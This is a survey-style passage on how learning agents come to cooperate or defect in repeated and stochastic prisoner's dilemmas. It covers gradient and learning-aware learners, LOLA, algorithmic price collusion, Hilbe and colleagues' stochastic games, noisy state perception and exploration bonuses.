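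### Why independent gradient learners tend to defect

Gradient learners have no such selection mechanism, and the basins for the two-valued record already showed how often they end up defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* offers a simple explanation for agents that respond to their partner's last action. Let p be an agent's probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and q its probability of cooperating after its partner defected. If agent 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds in the long run, agent 2 cooperates in a share

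x₂ = q₂ + (p₂ − q₂)x₁

Agent 1's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁. Each extra unit of cooperation by agent 1 lowers that payoff by c and raises it by b(p₂ − q₂) through agent 2's response. So agent 1 raises both of its probabilities if p₂ − q₂ is above c/b and lowers both if it is below.

When the benefit of cooperating is twice the cost, an agent's probability of cooperating after cooperation (p) must be at least 50 percentage points higher than its probability of cooperating after defection (q), or its partner will learn to defect. If p and q start at random between 0 and 1, only one agent in eight is that responsive. Two agents that start by tossing a coin are not responsive at all. Under gradient ascent with small, equal steps, they become more responsive because q falls faster than p. But when q reaches zero, p is only about 0.29, below the 0.5 needed, and both agents end up defecting permanently.

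Large groups can escape mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies* simulates 2,500 agents that all play each other and follow the gradient of their average payoff. The whole population ends up defecting if every agent learns at the same rate, but ends up close to generous tit-for-tat if learning rates vary widely. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections.

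Slow learners can restore cooperation. At first everyone gains by cooperating less, and the fast learners quickly lower both p and q. Some slow learners still have a high p when most of the population has become unforgiving. From then on, the gradient lowers their q but barely changes their p, so they become highly responsive. If there are enough of them, cooperating becomes worthwhile again for everyone.

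Generous tit-for-tat has a responsiveness of exactly c/b, so an agent facing it gets the same payoff whatever it does. This makes the outcome fragile. After a random disturbance, populations with uniform learning rates never recovered in 500 simulations, while those with varied rates always did.

None of this helps an isolated pair of agents. Random noise in the updates also lets a population with uniform learning rates learn to cooperate, but a pair with the same kind of noise still learns to defect. With the two-valued record, a large difference in learning speed between two agents made cooperation less likely.

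Changing the update rule can help a pair, though. In *Policy Gradients in Prisoner's Dilemma with Noisy Observations*, Sakamoto, Abe and Iwasaki (2021) gave each of two agents a private signal of the other's action, and payoffs that revealed nothing more than the signal did. Each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.1 for defecting alone. The agents remembered their own last action and last signal, and learned over 500,000 matches in each of 30 trials.

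| Learning rule | Rounds of mutual cooperation at the end | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Rare actions updated as strongly as common ones | 14% | 0.16 |
| The same, plus a constant push towards rare actions | 66% | 0.67 |

Ordinary policy gradient scales each update by how often the agent takes the action, so an agent that has nearly stopped cooperating learns little more about cooperation. The push in the last rule comes from models of mutation in evolution. Agents that used this rule learned win-stay, lose-shift, except that they defected in the first round. In this experiment, each agent's signal was wrong only 4% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the other agent's signal was wrong too, so the agents mostly agreed about whether their actions had matched. Win-stay, lose-shift would work less well with independent errors,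 and at the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 it would not be an equilibrium even without errors.

### Gradients that take the partner's learning into account

Unlike an independent learner, a learning-aware agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) study such agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1.

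Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of matches against the same partner, which updates its policy between matches. The agent can respond to the whole series, and its gradient credits each action with the payoffs from later matches as well as the current one. The partner usually learns from a batch of parallel matches, so any single action shifts its update only slightly. Meulemans and colleagues account for this by crediting each action with the average later payoff across the batch, then summing these small effects instead of averaging them.

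Against an independent learner, the learning-aware agent learns to extort rather than cooperate. It makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner but keeps the larger share of the gains. It learns this policy even when it starts out always defecting. If two agents that have learned to extort then play each other and keep learning, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and they end up cooperating.

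Whether learning-aware agents come to cooperate therefore depends on who is in their training group. When the group also included independent learners, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other. Playing independent learners gave them a reason to abandon permanent defection, and playing each other gave them a reason to abandon extortion. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. These agents do not update between the matches of a series, so none of them sees a partner learn or can discover that its own behaviour affects what a partner does later.

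The same reasoning explains an older, somewhat puzzling result. In LOLA, an algorithm Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent assumes that the other is about to take a few ordinary gradient steps and chooses its own step accordingly. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues find that this works when the agents look only a few steps ahead. The imagined partner then still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort its partner. When the agents look many steps ahead, the partner each one imagines has become an ordinary learner. Both agents try to extort this imagined partner, and both get low payoffs.

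Learning awareness can thus produce cooperation at payoffs where independent gradient learners mostly defect, but the agents have to observe a partner through many updates, and LOLA also requires access to the partner's policy parameters. In the two-agent game with a record, both agents are independent learners and have neither kind of information.

### When buyers pay for the cooperation

In a market, two firms that cooperate in this sense keep prices high, so their customers pay more. This worry motivates much of the research on cooperation between learning agents. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, two or more Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices at the same time. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how the algorithms learned, without being programmed to do so, to punish a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices and then to return slowly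 to high ones.

Those algorithms could see each other's prices. In 2021 Calvano and colleagues studied imperfect monitoring, with two firms that choose quantities while demand varies at random. These firms face the same problem as Green and Porter's cartel. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that similar collusive behaviour appeared. So noise in the signal does not by itself protect buyers from algorithms that learn to collude.

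Wang and Wu's theory supports the same conclusion. In their model of firms that choose quantities, sufficiently patient firms with long enough recall and accurate enough signals always end up with profits above the competitive level, given suitable learning parameters. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. Longer recall, which helps the players in a prisoner's dilemma, harms customers in this setting.

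However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can sustain high prices without punishment. A regulator would miss such cases if it forced one algorithm to cut its price and watched for retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulations. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and it points out that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

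The field evidence does not depend on a particular algorithm. Bertrand and colleagues cite Assad and others' study of German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Adopting it raised profit margins only where several competitors used such software.

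## When the state also changes the payoffs

In the game with a record, the state matters only because agents respond to it. The state of a shared resource also affects payoffs directly. If herders overgraze a pasture, next year's grass will be poorer whether or not anyone punishes them. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies cooperation when players' actions also determine how much they can gain in the next round.

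### The same transition rule with two different games

Their main example has two states, with a prisoner's dilemma in each. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but it raises the other player's by 2 in the better game and only 1.2 in the worse one. The players are in the better game if both cooperated in the previous round, and in the worse game otherwise. The state therefore changes in the same way as a record that is never wrong, and the better game has the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 used so far. Because the state now affects payoffs directly, it counts as payoff-relevant even under the narrow definition of Markov equilibrium.

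Hilbe and colleagues simulate evolution in a population of 100 players. Each player follows a deterministic strategy that responds to both players' last actions, but makes the opposite move by mistake 0.1% of the time. Everyone plays everyone else, without discounting. A randomly chosen player then compares its average payoff with another player's. The better the other player has done, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Occasionally a player tries a random strategy instead.

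Across 100 simulations, populations in the changing game moved quickly towards full cooperation. Populations that always played the better game, or always played the worse one, cooperated little. So the possibility of ending up in the worse game helped cooperation, even though that game offers players less.

The contrast appears only when players are very patient. With discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, all three games produce substantial cooperation, because most matches end before anyone makes a mistake and grim trigger still works. In longer matches a mistake is likely to set off permanent defection, and only the changing game keeps cooperation high.

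A four-player version shows how much the speed of feedback matters. Each player can contribute 1 to a pool, which the game multiplies by a factor and divides equally among all four. The factor depends on how many players defected in the previous round.

| Effect of defection | Factor after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 defections | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
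| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earn the most under the harshest rule, even though its factor is never higher than those of the other rules and is often lower. They rarely defect, so they rarely face the low factors.

The direction of the feedback matters too. With two players and two states, there are eight deterministic rules under which the next state depends only on how many players cooperated. At the payoffs above, only two of them produce much cooperation. Under both, players move to the better game after mutual cooperation and to the worse one after mutual defection. The two rules differ only in which game follows when one player defects, and this has little effect on cooperation.

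Some feedback rules out cooperation. In an example from Hilbe and colleagues, the first player to defect alone receives b in every later round and the other loses c, whatever either does. Each player then wants to defect before the other can, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

### Two reasons to cooperate

In the simulations, cooperation mostly took the form of win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only after matching actions. Write b₁ for the benefit in the better game and b₂ for the benefit in the worse one. A player that defects against this strategy gains c at once. In the next round both players defect, which costs it b₁ − c. They then cooperate again, but in the worse game, which costs it another b₁ − b₂. Defecting does not pay if

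δ(b₁ − c) + δ²(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c

The first term comes from the partner's response and the second from the loss of the better game. With benefits of 2 and 1.2, the partner's response lowers the defector's payoff by δ, which is always less than the 1 it gained by defecting. Losing the better game lowers the payoff by another 0.8δ², so win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.66.

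This calculation also explains why the state after a lone defection hardly matters. Both players defect in the next round, and mutual defection pays 0 in either game.

Each incentive can also work without the other. Suppose that agents respond only to the state, and that the state follows the record's transition rule, with error probability ε. Let δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, so κ = 0.76.

- **Partner's response only.** The benefit is 2 in both states, and the partner cooperates conditionally, as in the game with a record. An agent that defects in the good state gains 1 and loses about 3.17.
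- **Loss of the better game only.** The benefit is 5 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, and the partner always cooperates. An agent that defects gains 1. Its partner will not retaliate, but the chance of playing the better game next round falls by 0.8. That game is worth 3 more, so the agent loses 0.76 × 3, or 2.28.

In the second case, unconditional cooperation by both agents is an equilibrium, which is impossible when the state only records past cooperation. In general, this equilibrium requires κ(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c. Conditional cooperation requires κb₁ ≥ c, whatever b₂ is, because conditional cooperators never cooperate in the worse game. For ε = 0, these are the conditions that Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. With Hilbe and colleagues' benefits, b₁ − b₂ is only 0.8, so the loss of the better game is never enough by itself to sustain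 unconditional cooperation.

Errors hurt unconditional cooperators much less than conditional cooperators. With benefits of 5 and 2 and an error probability of 0.1, unconditional cooperators cooperate in every round and spend a tenth of their time in the worse game, so their average payoff is 3.7. Conditional cooperators spend half of their time defecting and earn an average of 2.

The extra equilibrium also makes agents that switch to best replies more likely to end up cooperating. With these benefits, always cooperating is the best reply to itself, so three of the sixteen pairs of policies are equilibria, two of them cooperative. In the idealised version of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, with equal inertia and a random starting pair, the chance of ending in a cooperative equilibrium rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

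### When it helps to know the state

If the last actions alone determine the state, as in Hilbe and colleagues' main example, players who remember those actions can work out which game they are in, so being told does not help them. If the next state also depends on the current one, knowing the state can help or hurt.

In the timeout game, any defection in the better game sends the players to the worse game for exactly one round. Take benefits of 1.8 and 1.3, a cost of 1 and very patient players. Players who cannot see the state can try win-stay, lose-shift, but a defector then loses only one round of cooperation, because the players are back in the better game when cooperation resumes. That round is worth 0.8, less than the 1 gained by defecting. Players who can see the state can punish more harshly. After a defection, they defect in the worse game, defect again in the better one, and resume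 cooperating only when they are back in the worse game. A player who defects from mutual cooperation then loses 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1. In evolutionary simulations at these benefits, players who see the state learn to cooperate, while players who cannot see it mostly defect.

The result reverses with a small change to the rule, so that players leave the worse game only if at least one of them cooperates there. Under win-stay, lose-shift, they now have to resume cooperating in the worse game, so a player who defects loses 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the strategy works without any knowledge of the state. Players who see the state can drift to variants of the strategy that do almost equally well, and defectors can exploit some of those variants. Cooperation among players who see the state remains common but is somewhat lower than among those who cannot.

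Cases like the second are the exception. Across all deterministic two-state games of this kind, when payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, knowing the state usually raises cooperation or leaves it unchanged. Where it lowers cooperation, the effect is mostly small.

### How a noisy view of the state can help

*Noisy information channel mediated prevention of the tragedy of the commons* (Mondal and Chakraborty, 2025) models a game in which each player mistakes one state for the other with some probability. It uses benefits of 2 and 1.2, a cost of 1, a population of 100 and an evolutionary process like that of Hilbe and colleagues.

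The noise makes little difference for players who remember both players' last actions, but it matters a great deal for players who respond only to their partner's last action and the state they think they are in. Under Hilbe and colleagues' transition rule, these players cooperate little when they see the state perfectly, but mostly cooperate when their view of it is no better than a coin toss. The same happens in the timeout game. In the version where players have to cooperate to leave the worse game, noise instead lowers cooperation.

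The successful strategies play tit-for-tat in one state and always cooperate in the other. Without noise, both versions have a flaw, whichever state uses tit-for-tat. A permanent defector can exploit players who always cooperate in the worse game, keeping them there and earning 1.2 per round, more than the 1 that cooperators earn with each other. Players who use tit-for-tat in the worse game are safe from defectors, but a single mistake between two of them sets off alternating defections. Because they then never cooperate in the same round, they stay in the worse game and earn an average of 0.1 per round until another mistake.

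When the perceived state is a coin toss, both versions become the same strategy, in which the player always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection half the time. This forgiveness quickly ends the alternating defections. A permanent defector still receives cooperation in half of all rounds, but it always plays the worse game, so it earns only 0.6. If every round used the better game, it would earn 1, as much as the cooperators. Both forgiveness and the change in payoffs are therefore necessary here.

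This is consistent with the finding that errors in the record weaken conditional cooperation. A conditional cooperator responds only to the record, so an error in it makes the agent punish a cooperator or reward a defector. In Mondal and Chakraborty's model, players always see their partner's last action correctly. They misperceive only which game they are in, and this randomises how strictly they respond to a defection. When players make more mistakes in carrying out their own actions, cooperation falls in this model too.

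The benefit of noise also depends on Mondal and Chakraborty allowing players only deterministic strategies. Under this restriction, players forgive at random only when noise makes them misread the state. They would not need the noise if they could choose to forgive, for example, half of all defections.

### The game that learners in effect face

In each state, a learner in effect faces what Garrido-Merchán describes as an induced stage game, in which each payoff is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

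With benefits of 5 and 2, a cost of 1 and no errors, suppose that both agents will always cooperate from the next round on. The better game is then worth 3 more than the worse one, and they reach it only by both cooperating now. Leaving out an amount that is the same in every cell, the induced game in the better state is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 4 + 3δ | −1 |
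| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

If δ is below 1/3, this is still a prisoner's dilemma. If δ is above 1/3, each agent's best reply is to match the other's action, so the agents in effect face a Stag Hunt. The worse state has the same threshold.

These payoffs depend on what the agents will do later, so they change as the agents learn. If both agents expect to defect forever, the better game is worth no more to them than the worse one, so the term 3δ disappears and the payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma. Permanent defection therefore remains stable, even though patience makes cooperation stable too.

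Geng and colleagues prove that a set of policies is stable under Q-learning if every action it prescribes has a strictly higher value than the alternatives when everyone follows those policies. They tested this with the benefits above, a discount factor of 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.1. The agents updated their Q-values after every 64 interactions, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. In 100 runs that started with agents preferring defection in both states, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both.

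Exploration keeps disrupting conditional cooperation, so the learners did not settle on it, even though it easily satisfies the error-free condition. With an exploration rate of 0.01, two conditional cooperators would spend only about 0.25% of their time in the better game.

Such patient agents would learn to cooperate in the worse game too, rather than wait for both to cooperate by chance. If the partner cooperates conditionally, an agent that cooperates in the worse game has a 0.5% chance of meeting a random cooperative move and restoring the better game. At δ = 0.999, being in the better game is worth about 661 more than being in the worse one, so this chance is worth about 3.3, while cooperating lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1. Once the agent learns to cooperate in the worse game, its partner's best reply is to do the same.

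This explains how agents get from conditional to unconditional cooperation, but not how they escape permanent defection, which is also stable. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to chance. Estimates based on 64 interactions are noisy, and an unusual batch can make cooperation look better for long enough to change both agents' behaviour. In a separate test on a one-shot Stag Hunt, in which both players shared one Q-table, agents escaped defection faster with smaller batches. The calculated rate of escape falls exponentially with batch size. Learners that estimate values very accurately before each update, as Arslan and Yüksel's do with long phases, therefore could not escape defection this way.

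The simulation's parameters also favour cooperation. The better game adds 3 to the next round's payoff, three times the cost of cooperating, and the agents barely discount the future. The simulation does not show how often learners would escape from defection with weaker incentives.

### How exploration and patience combine

Exploration can also remove the defecting outcome. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study actor–critic learners, which estimate action values and use them to adjust a separate set of action probabilities. Each agent also receives a bonus for randomness, with weight η. A higher η pulls its policy more strongly towards choosing both actions equally often.

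The good state is a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Any defection moves the agents to a bad state, where both earn nothing whatever they do. In each round there, they have a 0.05 probability of returning to the good state. The analysis assumes that value estimates adjust much faster than policies, which removes the sampling noise. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, had developed a similar separation of timescales for learners in games with several states.

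Let x be the probability with which both agents cooperate in the good state. At a resting point of the learning process,

ln(x/(1 − x)) = A(x)/η

where A(x) is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. For δ = 0.9, solving the value equations gives

A(x) = 3.6x²/(1.045 − 0.9x²) − 1

This advantage is −1 against a partner that always defects, about 0.10 when both agents toss a coin, and about 23.8 when both always cooperate. The table gives the stable solutions for the four values of η that the paper illustrates.

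| Weight on randomness η | Stable probabilities of cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At η = 0.5, about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them do, as long as neither agent starts with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. By the formula above, the mostly defecting outcome disappears once η exceeds about 0.89. Too much exploration also undermines cooperation, and at η = 5.5 the agents choose almost at random.

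The discount factor determines whether any amount of exploration can have this effect. Exploration pulls a defecting pair towards a coin toss, so it can free them only if cooperating is the better action once they get there. When both agents toss a coin, the advantage of cooperating is

δ/(1 − 0.2δ) − 1

which is positive only if δ is above 5/6. At δ = 0.5, the other discount factor that Geng and colleagues examine, it is −0.44. Full cooperation is an equilibrium for agents that do not explore, but a stable outcome with x below 1/2 exists at every η.

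By the same test, a bonus for randomness fails in the game with a record at the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, where agents that start by tossing a coin learn to defect. The bonus can move permanent defectors closer to cooperating half the time, but it cannot make them cooperate more often than that.
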